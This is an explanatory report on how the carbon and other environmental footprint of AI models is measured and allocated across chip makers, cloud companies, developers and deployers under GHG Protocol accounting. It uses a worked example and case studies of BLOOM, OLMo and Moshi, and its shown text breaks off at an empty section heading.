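# Allocating responsibility for AI's environmental footprint across the model supply chain

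## The stages of an AI model's life and who controls them

The environmental footprint of an AI model is the resources used, and the emissions and waste released, in making, running and scrapping it. Electricity use and the resulting greenhouse gases get most of the attention, but chip factories and data centres also consume water, chips need mined minerals, and old servers become electronic waste. Analysts usually state the climate part in tonnes of CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent), a unit that converts every greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. A tonne of methane counts as nearly 30 tonnes of CO2e over a century.

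Several parties contribute to this footprint. A cloud company owns data centres and rents out their computers. A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. Data suppliers provide what the model learns from, and include newspapers whose archives go into the training text and firms that pay people to label images. A deployer uses the model in its own product or work, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. Each of these parties, as well as the users, can reasonably argue that someone else is responsible for a given tonne of emissions.

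### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Much of this electricity went to services other than AI, such as email, streaming and banking. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts the consumption of AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh, about 0.5% of the world's electricity. Their consumption grew by 50% in 2025.

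Other estimates differ, partly because they count different things. The research firm Gartner, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026), puts AI-optimised servers at only 95 TWh in 2025, rising to 175 TWh in 2026. Gartner lists cooling separately, whereas the 155 TWh estimate includes it. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI energy use*, estimates AI power capacity at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. It multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. That capacity would use about 263 TWh if it ran at full power all year, but chips do not run at full power all the time, and many of them went on sale late in the year.

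In April 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, around 3% of global demand. By November, its World Energy Outlook put the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) gives the corresponding emissions projection. If both projections start from the same year, a 70% rise in emissions alongside a doubling of electricity use means that emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about 15%. The IEA expects that in 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the US, coal nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables about 70% for data centres in the European Union. Data centres already use more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and over a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data.

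Most of the electricity AI uses probably goes to inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The IEA's fuller 2026 report, as quoted in the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*, found that the balance had "already shifted decisively from training to inference". Our World in Data makes a cruder comparison, in which training Grok 4, a large 2025 model from xAI, took an estimated 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the electricity AI used that year. This is weak evidence by itself because it compares one training run with the whole industry and leaves out all other runs and experiments. It is still plausible that inference uses more than training, given how many people now use these systems.

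### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a developer rents servers from a cloud company to train a base model, a general model that others adapt or build on. It then sells access to three deployers: a software firm for its coding assistant, a bank for answering customers' questions, and a hospital group for drafting letters to patients. Over its lifetime the model processes 100 trillion tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and usage is billed by the token. A short word is often one token and a long word several. The software firm's users account for 50 trillion tokens, the bank's for 30 trillion and the hospital group's for 20 trillion.

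Training emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2e. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, give the usual formula for a figure like this:

Emissions = power × running time × PUE × carbon intensity of the electricity

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Suppose the computers draw 10 megawatts for 2,000 hours (nearly twelve weeks), which uses 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or millions of kilowatt-hours). With a PUE of 1.25, cooling and power losses add a quarter, bringing the total to 25 GWh. If the local grid emits 400 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, that produces 10,000 tonnes, which covers only the electricity for the final training run. By the estimate above, Grok 4's training used about twelve times as much electricity, so the invented model is much smaller than the largest models.

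### From chip making to retirement

*From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works on AI's environmental impact, divides a model's life into eight stages. The stages overlap and repeat in practice, but their order is convenient to follow.

The first stage is hardware manufacturing, which consists of mining raw materials, fabricating chips and assembling servers. Emissions from making equipment are called embodied emissions, as opposed to the operational emissions from running it, for example during training. This stage also uses water and minerals. The chip maker runs the factory, pays its electricity bill and could switch it to cleaner power. The cloud company influences this stage indirectly by deciding how many servers to buy and how long to keep them.

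The next stage is building the data centre, which takes cement, steel and land. Contractors pay for the power on the building site, but the cloud company makes the choices that matter, and the biggest is location. On a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 400, the same 25 GWh of training would emit 1,250 tonnes. The cloud company also picks the cooling system, which can involve a tradeoff between carbon and water, since evaporative cooling tends to save electricity but consume water.

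Data collection is a smaller stage. The developer decides what to gather and pays to store and filter it. But when the developer's software copies a website, the site's owner pays for the electricity the site's servers use to respond, whether or not the owner wanted the visit. Developers also increasingly train on text generated by other models, which *From Cradle to Cloud* describes as an emerging energy hotspot. Developers can reduce this stage's footprint by reusing existing datasets.

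Before the final training run, the developer runs experiments to test designs and settings, which can add substantially to the total. The developer controls how many experiments to run and most of what determines the final run's electricity use: the size of the model, the amount of data and, often, which of the cloud company's regions to use. The cloud company pays the utility and recovers the money through its rental price. It controls the PUE and the power contracts, so neither party can minimise the 10,000 tonnes alone.

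After training, developers and deployers adapt the model. One way to do this is fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose. For example, the bank might train the model on its past correspondence so that the answers match its house style. The bank decides whether to fine-tune the model, and pays for the electricity through the fee it is charged by the cloud company or the developer. It could often avoid the extra training by writing better instructions for the model.

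Control is most divided during deployment and inference. The user decides whether to ask and how much to ask for. The software firm decides whether its assistant calls the model once per request or fifty times, and whether a smaller model would do. The developer decides how efficiently the model runs, and the cloud company decides how fully it uses its servers. The cloud company again pays the utility, and the cost passes down the chain through token prices. It often does not reach the user, who may have a flat subscription or a free account and so no financial reason to ask for less. Choices at this stage can greatly affect energy use. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps on its own) can use hundreds or thousands of times more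 energy per query than simple text.

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, changes both who pays and who decides. If the developer had published this model's parameters, the hospital group could run it on a server on its own premises. The group would pay the utility directly and choose its own power supplier, and the developer might never learn that the server existed.

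Deleting a model at the end of its life has almost no environmental impact, but disposing of the hardware is a problem because it contains toxic materials and is hard to recycle. The cloud company decides when to retire a server and who receives it, and the recycler pays for the power to process it. A server usually outlasts the models it runs, so the footprint of its disposal is shared among many models.

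Most of the works in the review cover training and inference, and far fewer cover datasets, adaptation or disposal. They report energy and carbon much more often than water, materials or toxicity, so a model with a low published carbon figure may still have other large environmental impacts.

### The vocabulary of footprint accounting

AI's environmental footprint can be counted by product or by company. Life-cycle assessment (LCA) adds up a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for applying it to AI models and describe its four steps under the standards ISO 14040 and 14044. The analyst defines the goal and scope, lists the resources used and pollution released, converts that list into impacts such as global warming or water depletion, and interprets the result. Company carbon accounting determines which emissions belong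 in an organisation's annual report and sorts them into three scopes defined in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard.

| Term | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The line between the activities an analyst counts and those left out | Counting the final training run but not the experiments |
| Functional unit | The unit of useful work to which the analyst assigns impacts | One million tokens, or one drafted letter |
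| Allocation | Dividing the impacts of one shared process among products or organisations | Splitting the 10,000 tonnes by token use: 5,000 to the software firm, 3,000 to the bank, 2,000 to the hospital group |
| Amortisation | Spreading a one-time impact over all the work done later | 10,000 tonnes over 100 trillion tokens is 100 grams per million tokens |
| Scope 1 | A company's direct emissions | Diesel burned in the cloud company's backup generators |
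| Scope 2 | Emissions from the energy a company buys | The 10,000 tonnes, in the cloud company's accounts |
| Scope 3 | All other emissions in a company's value chain | The same 10,000 tonnes, in the developer's accounts |
| Location-based | Counting electricity at the local grid's average emissions | 25 GWh at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour: 10,000 tonnes |
| Market-based | Counting electricity by the clean-power contracts a company holds | Wind contracts for all 25 GWh: zero tonnes |

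Kim and colleagues explain that a company that trains a model in its own data centre reports the emissions under Scope 1 or 2, while one that rents from a cloud company reports them under Scope 3.

Small differences in the first two rows can outweigh everything else. Fernandez and colleagues point out that estimates of the water that language models consume have differed by orders of magnitude, partly because only some analysts included water used off site. What analysts count matters just as much for energy. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing, account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, so an analyst who measures only the GPUs misses more than half.

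### Causing, controlling and benefiting

One of the 10,000 tonnes came from a gas-fired power station. The cloud company bought the electricity, the developer ordered the training run, and the bank's customers are among those who get quicker answers as a result. Measurements can establish how much gas the station burned, but not whether the emitter, the buyer or the beneficiary is responsible for the tonne. Company accounts partly avoid this choice by letting several firms report the same tonne. But anyone who wants shares that add up to 100% has to choose a principle, and "responsible" has at least three possible meanings.

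In one sense, a party is responsible for an emission if it would not have happened without them. The power station, the cloud company, the developer and the chip maker all meet this test. Each is then responsible for the full 10,000 tonnes, so the test helps show what a decision changes but is a poor way to divide a total. It is also hard to apply when decisions happen at different times. Training was already over when the bank signed its contract, so nothing the bank did could undo it. But developers train models because they expect customers like the bank. Whether the bank caused any of the training depends on whether one considers its own purchase or the demand it is part of.

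A second meaning is control, or having been able to reduce the emissions. In the example, moving the training run to the cleaner grid would have saved 8,750 tonnes, and only the developer and the cloud company could have moved it. This principle is appealing because it assigns responsibility to those who can act. But control requires information, and a deployer cannot choose the cleaner model if it cannot find out what each one emits. *From Cradle to Cloud* notes that developers mostly do not disclose the size of these impacts.

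The third is benefiting. It seems fair that those who use a model should answer for its footprint, and token counts make it easy to divide responsibility among them. But token counts are a rough guide to benefit. A token in a hospital letter may be worth far more than one in a discarded draft of code, and the developer and the cloud company profit too. If the developer had trained the model and then shelved it, no one would have benefited, so an account based purely on benefit could not assign the 10,000 tonnes to anyone.

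The choice between control and benefit as the basis for responsibility matters most when a model's parameters are public. If a hospital group downloads the model and runs it on its own hardware, a rule based on control assigns the emissions from running the model to the hospital group and those from training to the developer. A rule based on benefit would also assign the hospital group part of the training emissions, even though it had no say in the training.

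## How company carbon accounts assign AI emissions

Under company carbon accounting, several firms report the same tonne of CO2e, each under a category that depends on its connection to the source of the emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a partnership of companies, governments and non-profits convened by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, writes the rules. More than 22,000 companies disclosed environmental data in 2025 through CDP, a reporting platform that draws on the Protocol's standards, according to the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026).

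### One training run in six sets of accounts

Training the base model in the running example emits 10,000 tonnes, all of it at power stations. The companies that own the power stations report those tonnes as Scope 1. The cloud company buys the electricity and uses it in its servers, so it reports the same 10,000 tonnes as Scope 2.

The developer has bought computing rather than electricity. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard* (2011) splits Scope 3 into 15 categories, and rented computing belongs in category 1, purchased goods and services. This category covers "cradle-to-gate" emissions, meaning all emissions from making a product up to the moment the buyer receives it. The developer therefore reports 10,000 tonnes too. The deployers buy access to the model, also a purchased service, so part of the training emissions reappears in category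 1 of their accounts. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper for companies that buy AI services, uses category 1 whether a firm buys from the developer or through a cloud company.

The table below gives emissions in tonnes of CO2e by the location-based method. It divides training emissions among the deployers by token use, which is only one possible rule, and leaves out chip manufacturing, gas extraction and power line losses.

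| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power companies | 10,000 | | |
| Cloud company | | 10,000 | |
| Developer | | | 10,000 |
| Software firm | | | 5,000 |
| Bank | | | 3,000 |
| Hospital group | | | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Together the companies report 40,000 tonnes for a training run that emitted 10,000. The Scope 1 and Scope 2 columns each total 10,000 tonnes. The Scope 3 column totals 20,000 because the developer and its customers both report the same emissions.

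The total depends on how many firms are in the chain. If the developer trained in its own data centre, it would report the 10,000 tonnes under Scope 2, the cloud company's row would disappear and the total would fall to 30,000. The total would also be 30,000 if the cloud company burned gas in its own turbines on site, since the tonnes would then be its Scope 1 and the power companies would have nothing to report. On-site gas generation is becoming common. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is meant to use power generated on site, with gas supplying nearly three quarters of that power. The total could rise by up to 5,000 tonnes if the software firm sells its coding assistant to businesses that also keep carbon accounts.

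Chip makers' accounts also include some of these emissions under Category 11, use of sold products, which covers the electricity that a company's products consume when customers use them. The maker of a component counts only the electricity that the component itself uses. If GPUs draw about 40% of an AI data centre's power, as Epoch AI estimates, their maker would report about 4,000 of the 10,000 tonnes.

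For the developer, the difference between Scope 2 and Scope 3 matters more than any of these totals, because the Protocol's main Corporate Standard requires companies to report Scopes 1 and 2 but leaves Scope 3 optional. A developer that rents all its computing can therefore comply without reporting any training emissions, while a competitor that trains an identical model in its own building must report all 10,000 tonnes. A developer that opts into the Scope 3 Standard must include the training emissions or disclose and justify leaving them out.

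### Why the Protocol accepts double counting

The overlap between companies' accounts is deliberate. The GHG Protocol gives the example of a coal mine that emits 5 tonnes, a power generator that emits 100, a utility that loses some of the electricity along its lines, and a final customer. Each company's three scopes add up to 105 tonnes, so together the four report 420 tonnes, four times what they emitted.

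The Protocol accepts overlap within Scope 3 because each company in a chain can do something different about the same emission. In the running example, the power companies can build wind farms, the cloud company can cool its servers more efficiently, the developer can train a smaller model, and the bank can buy from a developer with a cleaner model. If only one of them counted the emission, the others would have less reason to act. However, the Protocol warns against adding up Scope 3 figures across companies to find a region's total. Where a reduction earns a credit worth money, it advises companies to settle by contract who owns the credit.

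Counting the same emissions in several companies' accounts inflates reported reductions as well as reported emissions. Moving the training run to the cleaner grid would save 8,750 tonnes, but the six sets of accounts in the table would show a combined saving of 35,000 tonnes. The Protocol suggests that companies describe such a cut as joint work with their partners, which is accurate but easily left out of a press release.

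This defence is convincing if the accounts serve as a list of things each company might improve, but it doesn't help much in deciding the developer's share of the training emissions. It also depends on the figures responding to what companies do, and for deployers they often won't. Many deployers know only their spending, which they multiply by the sector's average emissions per dollar. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives the example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. The spending method yields 13.4 tonnes, while figures from the provider would yield between 3.2 and 4.5. With the spending method, the company could cut its reported emissions by negotiating a discount, but switching to a cleaner model at the same price wouldn't change them.

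### When the developer leases a whole data centre

Suppose the developer leases an entire data centre instead of renting servers by the hour, runs it and pays the electricity bill. The scope that the training emissions fall under then depends on how each company sets the boundary of its own operations. The Protocol lets companies choose between three methods. Under operational control, a company counts everything it runs. Under financial control, it counts everything whose finances it controls. Under equity share, it counts operations in proportion to its ownership.

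A developer that uses operational control counts the electricity as its own Scope 2, and a landlord that uses the same method reports it under Scope 3, in the category for assets it leases to others. If both use equity share, the result flips. The developer owns none of the building and reports the training under Scope 3, while the landlord reports it under Scope 2. The Protocol designed Scopes 1 and 2 so that two companies would never report the same emission in the same scope, but this works only if both companies choose the same method. For an ordinary rental, in which the landlord keeps ownership, the possible Scope 2 totals are:

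| | Landlord uses operational control | Landlord uses equity share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses operational control | 10,000 tonnes (developer) | 20,000 tonnes (both) |
| Developer uses equity share | 0 tonnes (neither) | 10,000 tonnes (landlord) |

In the bottom-left case, 10,000 tonnes appear in neither company's Scope 2 total, even though both have followed the rules. Those tonnes would still appear under Scope 3 if the companies report that category.

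The GHG Protocol is considering whether to drop some of the three methods or require a single one. It also plans to define operational control more clearly and give further guidance on co-location, where several tenants share a data centre. The definition matters because control is often split, as when a landlord runs the cooling and backup generators while the tenant runs the servers.

### When the developer gives the model away

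Releasing the model as open-weight would further change how its emissions are assigned. If running the model emits 200 grams of CO2e per million tokens, its 100 trillion tokens produce 20,000 tonnes. As long as the developer sells access through rented servers, these emissions are counted in the same way as those from training, first in the cloud company's Scope 2, then in category 1 for the developer and then for the deployers. If the hospital group downloads the model and runs it on its own premises, the 4,000 tonnes from its 20 trillion tokens become its own Scope 2, and the developer no longer buys any of that computing.

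Those 4,000 tonnes probably still belong in the developer's accounts, under category 11, use of sold products. Although the category's name refers to sold products, an endnote in the Scope 3 Standard extends downstream emissions to products that a company distributes without payment, and the GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* confirm this. The category is compulsory only for products that consume energy directly, and the Protocol's examples of these include web-based software. A file of model parameters is not quite web-based software, but it is much closer to software than to the products in the optional group, such as clothes that need washing.

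Category 11 also uses a different timescale, because a company reports the expected lifetime emissions of its products in the year it sells them. A carmaker that sells a million cars in 2010, each with a ten-year life, reports ten years of driving emissions in its 2010 accounts. By the same rule, a developer that released the model only as a free download would report the full 20,000 tonnes in the year of release, and would have to forecast use that it cannot observe. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, who all work at Amazon or its cloud business, note in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* that the total use of an open model may never be measurable.

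The Protocol encourages developers to count other people's use of their open-weight models, but makes it fairly easy to leave out. It calls a product "intermediate" if someone must process it further or build it into another product before its final use, and a base model that others fine-tune arguably fits this description. A seller that cannot reasonably estimate what will become of an intermediate product may leave out all the downstream categories for it, provided the seller discloses and justifies doing so. The Protocol does advise companies not to exclude anything likely to contribute significantly to their Scope 3 total, as the use of a popular model would. But this advice is worded as a "should", and only a "shall" marks a requirement in the Protocol's standards.

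The hospital group also takes on some of the model's training emissions, even though the download was free, because Category 1 covers goods that a company has "purchased or acquired". Its share depends on how a base model's training emissions are divided among users, and there is no agreed rule for this.

### Training in one year, use in the next

Company accounts cover one year at a time. Suppose the developer trains the model in 2026, the software firm signs up that autumn, and the bank and the hospital group follow in 2027. The developer reports all 10,000 tonnes of training emissions in its 2026 accounts. Category 1 requires the bank to include emissions from earlier years if they went into making what it bought, so some of the training emissions belong in its 2027 accounts. But no rule sets how much, and the developer's 2027 accounts contain no training emissions to pass on.

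The bank could defend several figures for its share of training emissions. If it takes a share of its supplier's emissions for the year, it reports none. If it takes a share based on its expected use, it reports 3,000 tonnes over the life of the contract. It could also report all 10,000 tonnes, on the grounds that the service required the whole model. If the software firm is the only customer in 2026 and uses the supplier's annual emissions, it reports the full 10,000 tonnes and looks far worse than the bank for buying the same product a few months earlier.

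Amortisation would close this gap, but the GHG Protocol rules it out in the nearest comparable case, Category 2, which covers capital goods (long-lasting purchases such as buildings and machinery). Financial accountants spread the cost of a server over its working life, whereas the Protocol requires the company that buys the server to report all the emissions from making it in the year of purchase. The Protocol acknowledges that this makes Scope 3 figures jump from year to year and suggests that companies explain the jumps in their reports.

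The GHG Protocol is considering whether its next edition should add depreciated or amortised figures for capital goods alongside the existing ones. The new figures would spread the emissions from a cloud company's server purchases over several years. They would not automatically do the same for training emissions, because a developer that rents computing has bought a service, not a capital good.

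The method in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* divides a model's training emissions across all the tokens it processes in its lifetime, then adds a share to each customer's footprint per million tokens. In the $100,000 example, training makes up 32% to 56% of the customer's footprint, depending on the model's lifetime token count. The white paper notes that no frontier model developer discloses this count, so customers have to guess it.

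### Company standards and product standards

Spreading training emissions over tokens is normal practice in product carbon accounting, which is separate from company accounting. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Product Standard and the similar ISO 14067, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are for measuring a single product's emissions over its life cycle. Bashir and colleagues explain that these are the right frameworks for a per-unit figure, whereas the company standard gives annual emissions without amortisation.

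The two kinds of standard give different answers for the running example because they measure different things. A company account for 2026 covers the emissions that the developer's activities led to that year, including 10,000 tonnes from training. A product footprint covers the emissions that go into a million tokens, including 100 grams from training if the model processes 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime. The three deployers' shares under product footprints add up to exactly the 10,000 tonnes that training emitted. However, the developer has to estimate lifetime use before it can publish the figure. If the model processes only 50 trillion tokens before the developer retires it, the true figure is 200 grams, and every customer has understated its share by half.

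Companies already use product emissions figures to fill in their annual accounts. In an example from the Scope 3 Standard, the chemical company BASF multiplied the quantity of each raw material it bought by the material's cradle-to-gate emissions per kilogram, covering about 90% of its purchases by weight. A bank could do the same with tokens if developers published emissions per million tokens and calculated them consistently. The ISO standards for life-cycle assessment don't guarantee that consistency because, Bashir and colleagues argue, they set out a procedure but leave the choices specific to AI open.

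The Protocol's ICT Sector Guidance, a 2017 supplement to the Product Standard, also leaves these questions open. It covers software and cloud services but predates today's large language models. Kim and colleagues conclude that the Protocol still lacks guidance tailored to digital and AI systems, which seems right at least for AI.

### How far the revision has got

The Scope 3 rules are under revision, but a new version is at least two years away. In December 2025 the GHG Protocol still expected to release a full draft of its main Corporate Standard for public comment in mid-2026 (*Phase 1 Progress Update*, 2025). In July 2026 the GHG Protocol (2026) announced that it would merge its company standards, including Scope 3, with ISO's equivalent into a single standard. It now plans to consult on the combined draft in the second quarter of 2027 and expects to publish the final version in the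 fourth quarter of 2028.

The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) contains working proposals from March, which the Protocol's standards board has not yet approved. Companies would have to separate their Scope 3 figures by type of data, so readers could tell measured figures from rough estimates. A deployer could estimate the footprint of a purchase from the supplier's company-wide average emissions only if the supplier's products were all much alike. That might rule out the method for a cloud company that sells everything from storage to AI training, but perhaps not for a developer that sells access to a few similar models.

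Another proposal would require companies to include at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions. This is stricter than the present rule, which sets no percentage, but it could remove AI from many deployers' accounts. If the bank's Scope 3 total were a million tonnes, its 3,000 tonnes of training emissions would be 0.3%, well inside the 5% it could leave out. The developer could not leave out its training emissions, because they would be a large part of its total.

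The working group has left several of the questions that matter most for AI to the second phase of its work, including the boundaries of category 11, the treatment of leased assets and possible amortised figures for capital goods. The GHG Protocol is also considering more prescriptive allocation rules, limits on spending-based estimates and, in the Corporate Standard itself, a requirement to report Scope 3. Under that requirement, a developer could no longer rent its computing and report none of the emissions. Even if the current timetable holds, companies will record the training runs of 2026 and 2027 under the 2011 rules, and many of those models may be out of service before the new rules take effect.

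## What counts as the cost of making a model

The 10,000 tonnes in the running example exclude the experiments before the final training run and the manufacture of the servers. A developer that includes these can report a total several times larger than a developer that counts only the final run, and both can call their totals the emissions from training.

Bashir and colleagues identify four choices that set the boundary of training. The analyst decides whether to count only the final run or also the experiments, failed runs and data processing, and whether to count the power drawn by the GPUs alone or also by idle servers, networks and cooling. The analyst also decides whether to include hardware manufacturing and which grid's carbon intensity to apply. The choice of grid changes the carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour but not the number of kilowatt-hours counted.

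### Four totals for BLOOM

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, a project that brought together over a thousand researchers in 2021 and 2022, trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives enough detail to show how the model's footprint changes with each choice of what to count.

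The final run took 1.08 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour). Luccioni and colleagues had no meter readings for the whole run, so they assumed that each GPU drew its rated power of 400 watts, which gives 433 megawatt-hours (MWh, or thousands of kilowatt-hours). They put the French grid's emissions at 57 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, so generating the GPUs' electricity emitted 24.7 tonnes of CO2e.

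The researchers measured the cluster in three states to find out how much power it used beyond training itself. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Switching the servers on without giving them any work added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109. Nearly half of the 200 kilowatts was therefore overhead, which adds 14.6 tonnes over the whole run and brings the total to 39.3.

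That total is probably somewhat too high because it counts the GPUs' idle power twice, once in their rated power and again in the overhead measurement. An estimate based on the measured 200 kilowatts over the run's 2,838 hours is about 32 tonnes.

Manufacturing adds 11.2 tonnes of CO2e to BLOOM's footprint. Luccioni and colleagues assumed 2,500 kg per server and 150 kg per GPU, spread those amounts over six years of use, and assigned BLOOM a share based on the hours it used. They left out network switches and cooling equipment for lack of data. Better data is slowly becoming available. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which covers a newer part of the same supercomputer, takes its figure of 164 kg per GPU from a footprint published by Nvidia, which covers only part of the manufacturing chain. The study also counts the power equipment,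 the cooling system and leaked refrigerant.

BigScience also trained several smaller models to settle BLOOM's design. The GPUs that trained one with 104 billion parameters emitted 15.2 tonnes, over 60% of the GPU emissions from the final run. The published total, which includes all the project's experiments and evaluations, is 123.8 tonnes, five times the GPU emissions from the final run.

| What the total includes | Added (tonnes of CO2e) | Total (tonnes of CO2e) |
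|---|---|---|
| GPU electricity for the final run | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Idle servers, networks and cooling | 14.6 | 39.3 |
| Making the servers and GPUs | 11.2 | 50.5 |
| Other models, experiments and evaluation | 73.3 | 123.8 |

All four totals use the French grid, which is unusually clean because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. BLOOM's final run used a third more electricity than that of OPT, a model of similar size from Meta, but emitted only about a third as much. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a later family of models, applies the US average of 385 grams per kilowatt-hour to every model it compares. At that rate, BLOOM's 433 MWh would produce 167 tonnes instead of 24.7. Outside estimates can be badly wrong when the training location is unknown. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates BLOOM's footprint at 220 tonnes, against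 published figures of 50 to 80, because of its assumptions about the training location and electricity source.

Manufacturing's share of the total also depends on the grid. It is 22% of BLOOM's 50.5 tonnes, but would be about 4% on the running example's grid of 400 grams, because electricity emissions would be much higher while manufacturing emissions stayed the same. If a company used clean-power contracts to claim zero emissions for its electricity, its total would include only manufacturing.

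Bashir and colleagues would include manufacturing emissions in any published footprint but leave them out when deciding where to run a job. By then the factory has already released them, so no scheduling decision can avoid them.

### The final run's share of BLOOM

Bashir and colleagues put the final run at 37% of BLOOM's 123.8 tonnes. But the final run's 50.5 tonnes is 41% of that total, so the two figures are inconsistent.

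The 37% covers GPU electricity only. The final run emitted 24.7 of the 66.3 tonnes from all the project's GPU work. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's own paper on the model, already omits this qualification and describes the 37% as a share of overall emissions.

The 123.8-tonne total also looks like a mistake. Luccioni and colleagues attribute 73.3 tonnes to manufacturing and idle equipment for the entire project. Adding the project's 66.3 tonnes from GPU electricity gives 139.6. They seem to have added the 73.3 to the final run's 50.5 instead, which counts the final run's manufacturing and idle emissions twice and leaves out the GPU electricity of every other experiment. With 139.6 as the total, the final run's share is 36%, close to its 37% share of GPU electricity.

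Measured in GPU-hours, the share is only 31%, because many of the experiments ran on older GPUs that draw less power. These percentages all describe the same project, so a share is hard to interpret unless its unit is given.

### OLMo and Moshi

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo language models with unusually detailed records of how it made them. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers logged GPU power at sub-second intervals on one server per run and extrapolated to the others. Development emitted 159 tonnes, the final runs 312 and hardware manufacturing 22.

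Bashir and colleagues give the final runs' share as about 50%, but it is about two thirds in the original figures. The confusion comes from the 2025 paper's finding that development had about 50% of the impact of training, which means half as much as the final runs, not half of the total. A 2026 follow-up from the same institute repeats the misreading, describing the earlier result as 50% of total compute.

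That follow-up, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), found a much lower share for the next generation, Olmo 3. Its final runs took 18% of GPU-hours, excluding 4.9 million hours on a different type of GPU to generate training text. The whole project emitted about 4,251 tonnes. Morrison and colleagues attribute the change to a longer training process. After its main training on general text, Olmo 3 went through several further stages, including reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers. Each stage needed its own experiments. Development took 69% of GPU-hours for the main stage and more than 90% for every later stage.

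The final training runs' share of computing is lowest for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations in real time, at less than 4%. Kyutai, the French laboratory that built Moshi, gave López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues its logs of 3,534 training runs for *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). Design work and tuning took 71% of the computing, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. Another 11% went to safety analyses and ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a model to see how much it matters.

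López-Rauhut and colleagues offer three explanations for such a low share. Kyutai was a new laboratory, so it could not draw on earlier projects whose emissions were counted elsewhere. This kind of speech model was also new, so the team had few published results to guide it and had to run more of its experiments at full size. Finally, the logs included debugging and early exploration, which other studies often miss. Moshi's text model, a fairly standard component, supports the point about novelty. Its final run took 15.5% of the computing, compared with 3.9% for the main training stage of the speech model.

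The table applies each share to the running example, assuming that emissions follow the same proportions as the measured quantity.

| Project | Final runs' share | Measured in | Running example with development included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (2025) | 66% | Emissions from electricity | 15,000 tonnes |
| BLOOM | 37% | GPU electricity | 27,000 tonnes |
| Olmo 3 (2026) | 18% | GPU-hours | 56,000 tonnes |
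| Moshi | Under 4% | GPU-hours | Over 250,000 tonnes |

Moshi's ratio doesn't represent ordinary text models well, but the Olmo 3 figure is not an outlier. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model, puts the logged main training runs at about 2 million of the 9 million GPU-hours the project received.

### What company spending suggests

Few commercial developers publish anything comparable, but some disclose what they spend. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

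Only the figures for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax draw on company filings, which the two companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that about $500 million of $5 billion went to final runs in 2024. The filings give only total research computing, so Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the computation each model needed and an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. MiniMax's final-run share depends heavily on a single video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%.

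Shares of spending only approximate shares of emissions. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, but it draws less power when idle, and GPUs are idle more often during experiments. This made little difference for Olmo 3, whose development took 82% of GPU-hours and 81% of GPU energy. A bigger problem is that company-wide spending includes basic research and work on unreleased models, so it doesn't measure the cost of making any particular model. Even so, the estimates make it very unlikely that final training runs account for most of a leading developer's research emissions.

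### Who carries failed runs and unreleased models

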